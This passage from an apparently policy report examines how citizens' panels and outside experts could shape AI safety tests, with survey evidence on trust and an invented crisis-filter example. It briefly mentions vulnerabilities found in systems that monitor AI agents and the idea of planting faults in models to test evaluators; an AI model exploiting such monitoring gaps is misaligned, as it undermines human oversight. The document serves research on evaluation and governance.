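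An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used an automated method and a researcher's reading to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not check the final proposals with participants, so it may have misread what some of them wanted.

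Changes to the Spec can affect safety tests indirectly. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and the company uses a set of challenging prompts to measure how well its models follow it. If public input changes a rule, an answer that used to pass may now fail. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. A test that reflected this preference would need prompts that hint at suicidal intent as well as prompts that state it explicitly. But participants did not write test prompts or say how often a model may fail them.

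### Forums where participants deliberate

Meta's community forums, run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, come closer to a citizens' panel because participants hear evidence and talk to one another before they answer. Polling firms recruit a representative sample in each country, and participants get help with equipment, internet access and childcare if they need it. Participants study briefing materials, talk in groups of 8 to 10 on a platform with an AI moderator, and question experts. Surveys before and after measure how much the discussion changed their opinions.

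Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part in the November 2025 forum. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and civil society groups vetted the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these uses if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. The Stanford lab has planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

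A developer could turn the wish for approval into a test by giving an agent 1,000 purchases to make and counting how often it pays without asking. Somebody would then have to decide whether one unapproved payment in 1,000 is tolerable, and whether a $5 payment should count the same as a $5,000 one. The forum's guiding questions were much broader, covering how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them.

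None of these exercises gave the public a direct say in a test, and none obliged a company to follow the results.

| Exercise | Participants | What they commented on | Effect on tests | Company bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 in the United States | Principles for training an experimental model | None | No |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should deal with users | None reported | No |
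| Meta, 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Personalised AI agents | None reported | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Rules for model behaviour | Possible, through the Model Spec | No; internal reviewers decided |
| Six companies, 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | Limits on AI agents and users' control over them | None reported | No |

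Meta says that the results inform its decisions, but it names only one product change that came from them. After a forum on harassment in virtual worlds, it offered the people who build those worlds an automatic speech detection tool. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists what participants supported but no change that followed. A Meta governance official told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", but that the company was still working out how best to use such input.

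### How a citizens' panel on evaluation would work

A panel on safety tests could use most of these forums' procedure, but it would need a narrower question and a requirement that the company reply.

The organisers would invite several thousand people at random. From those who accept, they would draw perhaps 40 to 100 by lot, matching the population by age, sex, education and region. People who accept are likely to be more interested in AI than those who don't. The organisers can partly correct for this by asking everyone beforehand how worried they are about AI and matching the panel to a national poll on the same question. Pay and childcare would make it easier for people with little money or spare time to take part.

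The panel would then need a briefing. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a three-month briefing for a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. Over a two-year term, the council would choose three model constitutions, and developers would have to adopt one to qualify for certain federal contracts. A panel answering a single question might need only a few weekends. Whoever writes the briefing can steer the result, so experts who disagree with one another should check it before the panel sees it.

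Members would deliberate in small groups, question witnesses and then compare their reasons as a full panel. The company's staff could give evidence but would leave the room while the panel deliberated. A secret vote would protect members who disagreed with the loudest speakers, and the panel's report should include the minority's reasons.

The question put to the panel matters most. It should offer choices that the developer could still make and whose consequences experts can explain. "Is this model safe?" is a poor question because much of the answer depends on facts that lay people can't judge. A panel could instead decide what mix of people should rate a chatbot's answers. That mix determined whether the invented chatbot described earlier passed or failed. The panel could also decide how long a company may keep flagged conversations to study misuse, since longer storage helps researchers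 but exposes more of users' private lives. The panel should be free to reject all the options and ask for another.

Finally, the company would publish the recommendations in full and reply to each by a date it had set in advance. It would have to give reasons for rejecting any of them. OpenAI did much of this for the experts who reviewed its gpt-oss tests. A second report some months later could show what the company had changed.

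### An invented example: detecting users in crisis

Suppose a company wants to detect users who may be about to harm themselves. Its filter has two settings, and specialists test both on 100,000 conversations, 100 of which involve a real crisis. These figures are invented.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Crises caught | 90 | 70 |
| Crises missed | 10 | 30 |
| Conversations wrongly flagged | 2,000 | 300 |
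| Share of flags that are correct | 4.3% | 18.9% |

Experts have to produce these figures by deciding which conversations were real crises, running the filter and counting its errors. But the figures don't show which setting is better. Higher accuracy doesn't by itself make setting B (99.7%) better than setting A (98.0%), because a filter that never flagged anyone would classify 99.9% of the conversations correctly and miss every crisis.

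Compared with B, setting A catches 20 more crises and wrongly flags 1,700 more conversations, or 85 extra wrong flags for each extra crisis caught. A is the better choice only for someone who thinks missing a crisis is more than 85 times as bad as a wrong flag. A psychiatrist can tell the panel what may happen to people the filter misses, and a statistician can explain the figures, but neither has special authority over how to weigh the two errors.

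The choice also depends on what happens after a flag. If the chatbot only shows a helpline number, a wrong flag is a minor annoyance, and many people would probably choose A. If the company alerts the police or a parent, a wrong flag could do harm, for instance to a teenager writing a story about suicide. People who learn that the company reports such conversations may also stop confiding in the chatbot. The panel could therefore recommend A for showing the helpline number and B for anything that involves another person.

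Members would need to know how uncertain the figures are. With only 100 crises in the sample, the true difference between the settings could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 crises caught per 100. Each extra crisis caught would then come with roughly 57 to 170 wrong flags. If members found 57 acceptable but 170 excessive, they could ask the company to test more conversations before they decided.

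The wording of the briefing could also sway the decision. About 96% of A's flags are wrong, and B misses three times as many people in crisis as A does. The panel should hear both facts, because a witness could favor A or B by truthfully stating only one of them.

Even the experts' count of 100 crises involves some judgement. A user who jokes about not wanting to wake up tomorrow may or may not be in danger. If the experts count only explicit statements as crises, both settings may look better than they are. The panel could ask to see some borderline conversations, with identifying details removed, and say whether the definition seems too narrow.

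### Whether lay people are competent to choose

The most obvious objection is that lay people don't understand AI well enough. One interviewee in *Going public* wondered what it means to engage people who are affected by advanced systems but know little about them. The pilot that Huang and colleagues ran produced poor data, which suggests that the problem is real when organisers don't prepare participants. Medicine has long dealt with the same difficulty, and two of the institute's interviewees suggested that AI companies could learn from how the US Food and Drug Administration involves patients in work on medical devices.

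Lay people already help decide whether research on human subjects may go ahead. Under US federal rules, a research ethics board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one who has no other connection with the institution. In Britain, lay people must make up at least a third of a health service research ethics committee. These boards judge whether a study's risks are reasonable given its likely benefits, and whether volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to. If a US board rejects a study covered by the federal rules, the institution can't carry it out.

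Lay members can work alongside specialists on questions of risk, as they do on ethics boards, and regulators are willing to give them a vote. This doesn't establish that lay members improve a board's decisions. Researchers would need an agreed standard for a good decision to measure that, and ethics boards often face questions on which informed people disagree. A single lay member among several scientists may also defer to them, which is a reason to let a citizens' panel deliberate separately.

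Patients also help to design clinical trials, for example by commenting on the information that volunteers receive. *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention in clinical trials* (Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 26 studies and combined 19 of them to estimate the effect on enrolment, meaning the share of people approached who agree to join. Involving patients or the public multiplied the odds of enrolment by 1.16 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.34). If 30% of people would otherwise have enrolled, that would raise the figure to about 33%.

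That effect is small, and its lower limit is close to no effect. Some studies also made other changes that may have contributed to it. Only five studies could be combined to show whether volunteers stayed in the trial, too few to give a clear answer. The review also did not measure whether patients' involvement made the trials safer, more accurate or more useful. Enrolment is easy to count, but it is more like whether people will use an AI company's reporting form than whether they would set a good limit for its filter.

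In an exploratory analysis, Crocker and colleagues found that enrolment improved much more when the people involved had lived with the condition under study (odds ratio 3.14) than when they had not (1.07). They did not design their review mainly to test this, so the result needs confirmation. It does suggest that a panel on crisis detection should hear from people who have been through a crisis, because members drawn by lot may not have that experience or may not want to discuss it.

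The evidence from medicine therefore supports giving lay people a say in choices like the one between A and B, but it doesn't justify replacing the experts who measure the rates. A panel would also be little help in deciding whether Mythos 5.1's performance on an RNA design task brings it closer to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, because members would have to rely on biologists for most of the answer. They could still say how certain the biologists should be before the company releases such a model.

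### Whose citizens count

People worldwide use the same few AI models, and a pandemic that began with help from one of them would cross borders. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their American sample doesn't represent everyone whom language models affect. OpenAI's participants lived in 19 countries, but all had to read English. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and governments.

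A panel of 100 people drawn in proportion to the world's population would have about 18 members from India and four from the United States. It would need interpreters, and its members would come from countries with very different laws and health services. A company could instead draw its panel in proportion to its users, but that would leave out people who don't use the product but may still be harmed by it.

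Separate national panels would work better for many questions. They could receive the same briefing in their own languages and answer the same question. If panels in ten countries all preferred A for showing a helpline number, the company could make A the default everywhere. If they disagreed about contacting the authorities, it could use different settings in different places. Disagreement would be likely, because some countries treat attempted suicide as a crime, and alerting the police there could put a person in custody. Meta found some support for local variation in its 2024 forum, where participants preferred AI agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones.

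Separate settings for each country don't help when the harm can cross borders. If a panel in one country accepted a higher risk of misuse for biological weapons, people everywhere would be exposed to it. These questions need either an international panel or a rule that follows the most cautious national panel. The rule would be simpler to organise, but it would let one small country overrule all the others, which many people would also consider unfair. Until an international panel exists, a developer could at least publish which countries its panels came from and avoid calling the result the view of the public.

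### Cost and delay

The practitioners the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed considered participation expensive, and a panel would take longer than a staff meeting. But Meta has paid for several forums, one with 1,545 participants, so the largest developers can evidently afford them. Smaller companies could share the cost, as the six did in 2025. Sharing also makes sense because many developers face the same choices, and a panel's view on how to weigh missed crises against wrong flags does not depend much on which company's filter makes the errors.

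Delay is a more serious problem. Developers already give some expert evaluators only days to test a model before release, which is too little time to recruit and brief a panel of citizens and let them deliberate. The panel would have to decide questions in advance, and the developer's staff would then apply its answers to each new model.

In the crisis example, the panel could limit how many extra wrong flags the company should accept for each extra crisis caught. Suppose it sets the limit at 50. Compared with B, setting A adds 85 wrong flags for each extra crisis caught, so the company would use B. A year later, engineers produce setting C, which catches 85 of the 100 crises and wrongly flags 700 conversations. Compared with B, it catches 15 more crises and adds 400 wrong flags, or about 27 per extra crisis, so the company should switch to C. Moving from C to A would catch only five more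 crises and add 1,300 wrong flags, or 260 per extra crisis, so the company should keep C. The staff could work this out in minutes without reconvening the panel.

A rule like this will eventually go out of date. If the company began calling the police after a flag instead of showing a phone number, a limit of 50 might become far too high. The panel could list the changes that would require a new decision, and the company could set a date for a review even if none of them occurs. Frazier's proposal has both features, with two-year terms and a way to reconvene the council if new abilities make the chosen constitutions inadequate.

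### Panels that companies ignore

All the exercises in the table above left the company free to ignore participants' recommendations. Managers may also press for a convenient result before there are any recommendations, as shown by the case of the employee whose superiors wanted a different answer from participants.

Publishing the panel's recommendations and the company's reply would make this harder to hide, though it would not prevent it. Outsiders could also tell a company that rejected a recommendation for a good reason from one that gave no reason. OpenAI's exercise shows why a company may want some freedom to reject recommendations. Participants judged single answers, while OpenAI's reviewers also considered whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, a risk nobody could see from one conversation. With a proper briefing, a panel could have considered that risk itself.

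Legal or contractual requirements could give panels more than an advisory role. Ethics boards can stop a study because the law gives them that power, and Frazier would use government contracts for a similar purpose. His council would choose the constitutions that set out how models should behave, but a US government centre would evaluate how well models performed under each one. To give citizens a say in the tests, the contracts would also have to require developers to use the panel's limits on errors.

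A developer could bind itself on a narrow question without waiting for a law. Before the panel meets, the company could make sure that it can run either setting A or setting B, then promise to use whichever one the members choose. The panel would then be deciding, which is the highest of the four levels of influence described earlier, while the company would keep control of everything else. If the company also agreed to publish which setting it was using, anyone could see if it broke its promise by later switching without calling the panel back.

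## Whether people trust safety analysis that a developer runs itself

A citizens' panel might have 100 members, while the product it advises on has millions of users. Almost all of those users must decide whether to believe the company's safety claims without seeing the tests, and who ran the tests is the easiest thing for them to judge.

### Legitimacy, trust and reliability

*Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) draws on social psychology research on fair procedures. People often accept a decision that goes against their interests if those affected had a voice and nobody with a conflict of interest controlled the outcome. One explanation is that people judge the procedure when they can't tell what the right outcome would be. Most people don't know whether a score of 0.87 on a virology test is alarming, but they can understand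 that the company designed and scored the test itself. The effect is weak among people who see only one outcome as morally acceptable, so a fair procedure is unlikely to win over someone who thinks no company should build the AI models being tested.

Trust goes further than perceived legitimacy, because someone who trusts something is willing to depend on it. The international survey *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) defines trust in AI as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system, for example by relying on its answers or giving it personal data. On average, 58% of respondents considered AI systems trustworthy, but only 46% were willing to trust them.

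A test deserves trust to the extent that its results are correct. Believing that the test was fair or relying on the product may lead people to trust it, but neither makes it more accurate.

### What a verdict of "safe" is worth

Suppose, for example, that 800 of 1,000 untested models are safe and 200 are unsafe. A lenient tester and a strict tester each pass 95% of the safe models, but the lenient one also passes 60% of the unsafe models, while the strict one passes only 20%.

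| | Lenient tester | Strict tester |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models passed | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe models passed | 120 | 40 |
| Chance that a passed model is safe | 760 ÷ 880 = 86% | 760 ÷ 800 = 95% |
| Chance that a failed model is unsafe | 80 ÷ 120 = 67% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |

A pass from the lenient tester adds little to what people already knew. About one in seven of the models it passes is unsafe, compared with one in five of all the models it tests.

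The calculation doesn't depend on who employs the tester. An in-house team that identifies four out of five unsafe models provides better evidence than an outsider that identifies two out of five. Independence helps only if it improves those rates. It may, because an outsider whose pay doesn't depend on the launch has less reason to explain away a bad result. But an outsider with only four days and a model that refuses every request could well miss more unsafe models than the staff would.

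A second tester can also add evidence, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. A model that passes one lenient tester has an 86% chance of being safe. Passing a second lenient tester raises that to 91% if the two make their mistakes independently, but the chance stays at 86% if the second repeats the first one's test and so makes the same mistakes. An auditor who reruns a badly designed test can therefore confirm the company's figures exactly and tell the public almost nothing new. An auditor who designs a different test is more likely to catch what the first one missed.

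Medical research offers some evidence that a sponsor's interests affect a study's results and that the study's design can limit this effect. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) combined reviews published between 1998 and 2023. They found that industry-sponsored studies were on average 1.4 times as likely as others to report statistically significant results that favoured the sponsor. The gap was much larger among observational studies, in which researchers analyse what happened to patients without assigning their treatment, than among randomised trials. Companies may also choose to fund drugs that already look promising, which would explain part of the difference. Still, researchers running a randomised trial have fewer choices once they have seen the data, and AI developers could limit their own choices similarly by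 fixing their pass marks in advance.

### Whom people want to test AI

Americans prefer independent testers. In a nationally representative Gallup survey, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, while 48% chose the government and 37% chose each company (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). People could choose more than one answer, and at least 9% must have chosen both independent experts and the companies, so some people who want outside tests also want internal ones.

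In the same survey, only 16% said that each company should be allowed to create its own rules on AI safety and security, less than half the share who would let a company run tests. The question was about regulation, so it doesn't directly measure opinions on evaluation design. But deciding what counts as a pass is more like writing a rule than running a test, so many people who would let a company run tests may object to it setting the pass mark.

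Support for outside review was even higher in a survey of 1,690 US adults in June 2026. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment (53% strongly supported it and 36% supported it). The published results for that question include no undecided respondents, since support and opposition add up to 100%. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, 30% chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Support for outside review is broad, but many who favour it may not have thought about who should do it.

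Trust in how companies handle AI more generally is low in the US. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and asked how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Only 8% answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit", and 59% answered "not too much" or "none", the same share as in August 2024. People who distrust companies don't necessarily trust the government instead, since 67% said they had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62%.

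A Gallup survey of 3,007 US adults in May 2025 was slightly more positive, with 31% trusting businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. Attitudes to AI became less favorable again in 2026, most of all among young adults. Gallup asked about businesses in general, which include companies that only use AI, such as a bank with a chatbot, as well as those that develop it. Neither Gallup nor Pew asked whether people believed a developer's published test results.

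The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine how the technology develops. Technology companies ranked fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. The institute has an interest in that result, but the ranking is consistent with Gallup's.

Outside the United States, opinion varies widely. The Melbourne and KPMG study surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. In emerging economies, 84% had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's interest, compared with 64% in advanced economies. People in emerging economies may therefore be much less suspicious of safety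 analysis that a developer runs itself.

The same study asked whether eight kinds of assurance would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party came last, at 74%. The right to keep one's data out of the system came first, at 86%, and monitoring of accuracy got 84%. Most people said yes to each kind, which is easy to do in a survey, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. Third-party assurance may have ranked low because people know what opting out means, while "assured by an independent third party" could mean anything from a week of testing to a signature.

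### Experiments with the same research and a different sponsor

People are not always good at predicting what would change their minds, but researchers can test it by showing readers identical work and varying only what they are told about who was behind it. The experiments below concern economics, food and medicine, so they can only suggest how people would react to an AI developer's safety report.

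Barrios and colleagues surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans. Participants read the main finding of a study and rated how much they believed it, from "not at all" to "completely". They then learned of a conflict of interest and said how it affected their belief. Although the researchers had told them that every article came from a highly reputable journal and met accepted standards, disclosing a conflict reduced trust by 28% on average. Trust fell by 37% when an author had received $10,000 in consulting fees, and by only 44% when the fee was $1 million.

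Control over data and publication mattered more. Trust fell by 52% when a company supplied private data and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12% when it waived that right. Anthropic's agreements with outsiders differ in a similar way, since SecureBio needs the company's approval to publish and METR does not. If readers of safety reports know these terms and react as the participants did, they should find METR's reports much more believable than SecureBio's.

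Experiments by Besley and colleagues come closer to outside participation because they varied who took part in the research. In the first, 526 people recruited online read about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fat in food are harmful. The partners in the study were some combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-governmental organisation. Participants then said whether they expected the partners to, for example, listen to one another or hide unwelcome findings, and their answers gave a fairness score out of seven. A second experiment asked 627 people about research on genetically modified grain.

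Including Kellogg's lowered perceived fairness by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Including the Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.41 and 0.27, less than half as much as Kellogg's lowered it. Including the university or the government agency made no clear difference to perceived fairness. People who considered a partnership fairer were also more willing to base their diet on its results, or more likely to want the government to act on them. This fits the theory that fairness produces legitimacy, though the experiments can't prove it.

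A third group explained their views in their own words. Seventy-seven percent made a negative comment about the partnership when it included Kellogg's, compared with 28 percent when it didn't. One participant thought the company's stake in the outcome made the results "completely invalid".

The evidence on doctors is more mixed. Barrios and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which physicians were half as willing to prescribe a drug tested in industry-funded trials as one tested in government-funded trials. In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility of biomedical research*, 50 hospital clinicians read about an invented antidepressant study. Those who learned of several conflicts found it less credible by 1.4 standard deviations, a very large effect. But one of the conflicts was the use of a ghostwriter, so the result doesn't isolate the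 effect of funding.

The best counter-evidence comes from *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised trial with 393 Dutch psychiatrists. Those who saw a note that industry had funded a clinical trial rated its credibility at 4.64 on average, and those who saw no note rated it at 4.76. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. The psychiatrists rated trials with positive results at 4.29 and trials with negative results at 5.10, so a positive result reduced credibility more than a funding note did. Those who saw no note may have assumed that a company had paid for the trial anyway.

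Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers asked about trust. Barrios and colleagues showed people a conflict of interest and immediately asked how it affected their trust, which invites them to lower it. The Dutch psychiatrists had no such prompt. The 28% figure may therefore exaggerate the loss of trust among people who read a report without being asked about conflicts. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites research showing that disclosure can sometimes raise trust, perhaps because readers reward the author's candour.

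### Audit labels and citizens' panels

These experiments didn't test whether a label such as "independently audited" makes people trust an AI system more. The 74% figure in the Melbourne and KPMG study is a reason to expect some effect, but respondents were predicting their own reactions to a label. The food experiments suggest that naming an outside organization would increase trust somewhat but wouldn't eliminate the suspicion that the company's own name arouses.

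There is even less evidence on citizens' panels. Besley and colleagues describe an earlier survey of people who attended advisory meetings of the US Food and Drug Administration. Attendees who considered the process fair were more willing to accept its outcome. But nearly everyone affected by an AI company's panel would learn about it from the news, if at all, rather than by attending.

The theory gives some reason to think that a panel could persuade people who weren't on it. People seem to care more about fair treatment when it comes from a group they belong to, and a bus driver or teacher on the panel may seem more like one of their own than a company's safety lead does. A panel that the company is free to ignore could have the opposite effect on anyone who notices. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of a national sample that a citizens' panel had chosen the limit on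 wrong flags in a crisis filter, then asking everyone whether they accept that limit. They could tell another group that the company had overruled the panel.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap. OpenAI also said that an update to its GPT-5 model had made bad responses to such users much rarer.

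More than 170 clinicians contributed to this work, drawn from OpenAI's network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Each did one or more of four tasks: writing ideal answers, analysing the model's answers, rating them for safety, or giving general advice. OpenAI's staff first mapped the possible harms and began to measure them, then asked outside experts to review the definitions. Clinicians also worked with the company on evaluations that it now uses to test new models before release. The outsiders were consulted on what to look for, and came closer to jointly designing the test material.

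The clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses and agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgements about whether a response was desirable. OpenAI calls this reliability "fair". How good it is depends on the share of responses the clinicians rated desirable. Two people who each approved a random half of the responses would agree 50% of the time by chance. If each approved a random 80%, they would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be barely better than guessing.

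OpenAI measured the improvement in several ways.

| | Fewer bad responses in real use (OpenAI's estimate) | Automated test score, previous GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 | Fewer bad responses than GPT-4o (clinicians' ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

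All the measures show improvement, which is some reason to believe that the model improved. But the improvement was smaller in the clinicians' ratings than on the automated test. In the first row, the share of responses that failed the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, compared with 39% in the clinicians' ratings. The two comparisons use different older models, so the figures needn't match. To find out whether the automated grader is too generous, somebody would have to compare its grades with the clinicians' on the same responses from the same pair of models.

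OpenAI acknowledges that something so rare is hard to count. It warns that small differences in method can change the figures significantly and that later estimates may differ materially from these. Invented error rates can illustrate how much. If a system flags 1,500 users in every million, matching the published 0.15%, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the people who aren't at risk, about 1,000 of those flags are mistakes. If it also catches 90% of the people who are at risk, the true number at risk is about 560, little more than a third of the estimate. If it instead wrongly flags no one but misses half the people at risk, the true number is 3,000.

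OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off but doesn't report the error rates behind its estimates, so readers can't correct them. This is the strongest reason for a critic to want independent proof, and involving 170 clinicians doesn't remove it. The clinicians could judge the answers they saw, but OpenAI chose the areas to study, counted the users and wrote up the result. Rumman Chowdhury's complaint about companies that write and grade their own tests applies to those steps, even though psychiatrists graded some of the answers.

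Clinicians whom OpenAI hadn't selected could check the system without publishing anybody's conversations. They could examine a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, with identifying details removed, and estimate how often the system was wrong. They would need a great many unflagged conversations to find a few missed cases, so the sample should favour those that the system had nearly flagged. Even with such a check, the published measures cover only what the model wrote. Whether people in distress fared better afterwards is harder to determine, but clinicians might have prioritised that question if they had designed the study from the start.

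### Credibility that outsiders haven't earned

Just reading the Union of Concerned Scientists' name made the food research seem fairer to people who knew nothing about what the group would do in the partnership. An AI company can benefit from an outsider's name in the same way, whether or not the outsider had the time or access to find anything.

In the example of the two testers, suppose that a company uses the lenient test and announces that a respected organisation took part. Readers assume that the test was strict and believe that a model that passed it has a 95% chance of being safe, when the true figure is still 86%. They think that one such model in 20 is unsafe, when it is about one in seven. Readers are misled even though the announcement is true and the outsider may have done its own small part well.

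Citing a large number of outside participants can mislead readers in a similar way. OpenAI's figure of more than 170 clinicians includes anyone who did at least one of the four tasks, so it doesn't show how many helped decide what counts as a dangerous answer. It would be more informative to report how many clinicians worked on the definitions, what they objected to and which objections led to changes. METR and OpenAI published much of this kind of information for the gpt-oss review.

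People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss sound work because a company did it. If the strict tester in the example were the company's own team, a public that assumed the worst would think the company's models were nearly three times as likely to be unsafe as they really were. If people trust a company no more for running good tests than bad ones, it has less reason to pay for good ones.

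At a workshop in October 2024, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad pointed out that there were no clear frameworks for judging which third-party evaluators are trustworthy, and in what areas, according to Freedom to Tinker, a blog on technology policy. Reputation is a poor substitute for such frameworks, because an evaluator can be excellent at biology and have nothing useful to contribute on psychosis.

One remedy is to test the evaluation teams themselves. A developer could train faults into some copies of a model, mix them with ordinary copies and see which ones each team passes. If a team passed four of 20 faulty models, the true rate at which it passes faulty models could plausibly be anywhere between 6% and 44%. That range is wide, but it would still distinguish the team from one that passes 60%. In-house and outside teams could take the same trial, so readers could judge both by their results rather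 than by who they are. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score would be only limited evidence that a team can find faults nobody has imagined.

### Whether designing a test earns more trust than checking it

None of the surveys and experiments described here tests whether people trust a safety evaluation more when outsiders designed it than when outsiders only checked it. Participants in the food experiments were told who the partners were but not who chose the methods. Barrios and colleagues varied who controlled the data and whether a company could review the paper, conditions that concern publication more than design. OpenAI didn't measure whether the clinicians' involvement affected trust.

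Researchers could run the experiment without much difficulty by writing one safety report with one set of results and randomly giving each reader one of four versions. In the first, the company designed and ran the test alone. In the others, an outside group checked the company's finished work, designed the test for the company to run, or did both. Readers would then rate how likely the model was to be safe and say whether the company should release it. If their answers varied as much as in the food experiments, about 170 readers per version would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, which is roughly the difference the Union of Concerned Scientists made in the first study.

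It would also help to ask readers afterwards what the outsiders had done. If most people who saw "checked by" remember it as "tested by", a company can get nearly all the public credit for outside participation by inviting a reviewer when it is too late to change the test.

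## What proprietary models and confidential results keep from outsiders

Most people can judge an outsider's part in a safety test only from the published report, and the company often decides what that report may contain. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, after Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Developers keep material secret for several reasons, some much better than others, and how much an outsider can still contribute depends on the reason.

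### Six kinds of secret

Customers' conversations are the clearest example of material a company shouldn't share, because the people who wrote them didn't expect strangers to read them. Outsiders who never see one can still help decide what counts as misuse, how staff should sample conversations to check and what error rate is acceptable for a filter. They can also test the filter on conversations volunteers write for the purpose. Citizen representatives lose little by not seeing real conversations. A panel on the crisis filter described earlier would need the error counts and a few invented conversations, and its members have as good a claim as anyone to say how a company should treat private messages.

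Legal privilege protects what a company and its lawyers tell each other when the company seeks legal advice. If the company shows that advice to an evaluator, it may lose the protection in a later lawsuit, so it has good reason to refuse. But in US law, privilege covers the communication, not the facts behind it. A log of what an agent did during a failed test doesn't become privileged because someone later emails it to a lawyer. Outsiders can therefore help decide, before anything goes wrong, which incidents staff must log and what each entry should contain. A citizens' panel could help set the deadline for notifying people harmed by an incident.

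Commercial secrets, including a model's architecture, the methods and computing power used to train it, and the company's plans, are harder to work around. Without this information, outsiders can still choose what to measure, which earlier period to compare it with and what result should make the company act, but they can't judge whether the company's explanation of a result is right. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic on a research advance that, according to the people involved, owed little to AI. The company called their account its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail. A citizens' panel that doesn't know how the company trains its models could still discuss what rate of progress is too fast for society to adapt to, but it would have to take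 the experts' word for the actual rate.

A vulnerability in a company's defences needs to stay secret only until someone fixes it. The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier both found vulnerabilities in the systems for monitoring AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. Publishing the details too early would help attackers, and might also help the agents if a later model were trained on the report. Outsiders who don't know about a particular vulnerability can still help decide which attackers the company should defend against, how quickly it must fix vulnerabilities and when it should publish the details. Citizen representatives could say whether the company may keep using a system with a known vulnerability.

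Knowledge that helps people build weapons may stay dangerous indefinitely, and a leak would put everyone at risk, not just the company. The laboratory details should stay with a few specialists. Other experts can help decide which attackers to consider, which people to compare the model with, and how much uplift should cause concern. They can also review a harmless substitute for the real test, such as an exercise with a safe microbe that requires the same skills. Citizen representatives can contribute least to the content of these tests, but they can help decide how certain the specialists should be before a model is released.

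Test questions lose their value once a model has trained on them, so they need to be kept from models more than from people. A panel member can read 20 questions in a closed room without doing harm, provided they take no copy away. Outsiders who see no questions can still specify the subjects, difficulty and scoring, and the human score to compare with. Testers can usually publish a set of questions once they retire it, and readers can then check whether the questions matched the specification.

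One document can contain several kinds of confidential information. The transcript of a cybersecurity test might include a customer's name, an unfixed security flaw and clues to how the company trained the model. If the company withholds the whole transcript on privacy grounds, it also hides passages that have nothing to do with privacy. The company would do better to remove each sensitive passage separately and give the reason for each.

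### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to limit it. If AI greatly speeds up AI development, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

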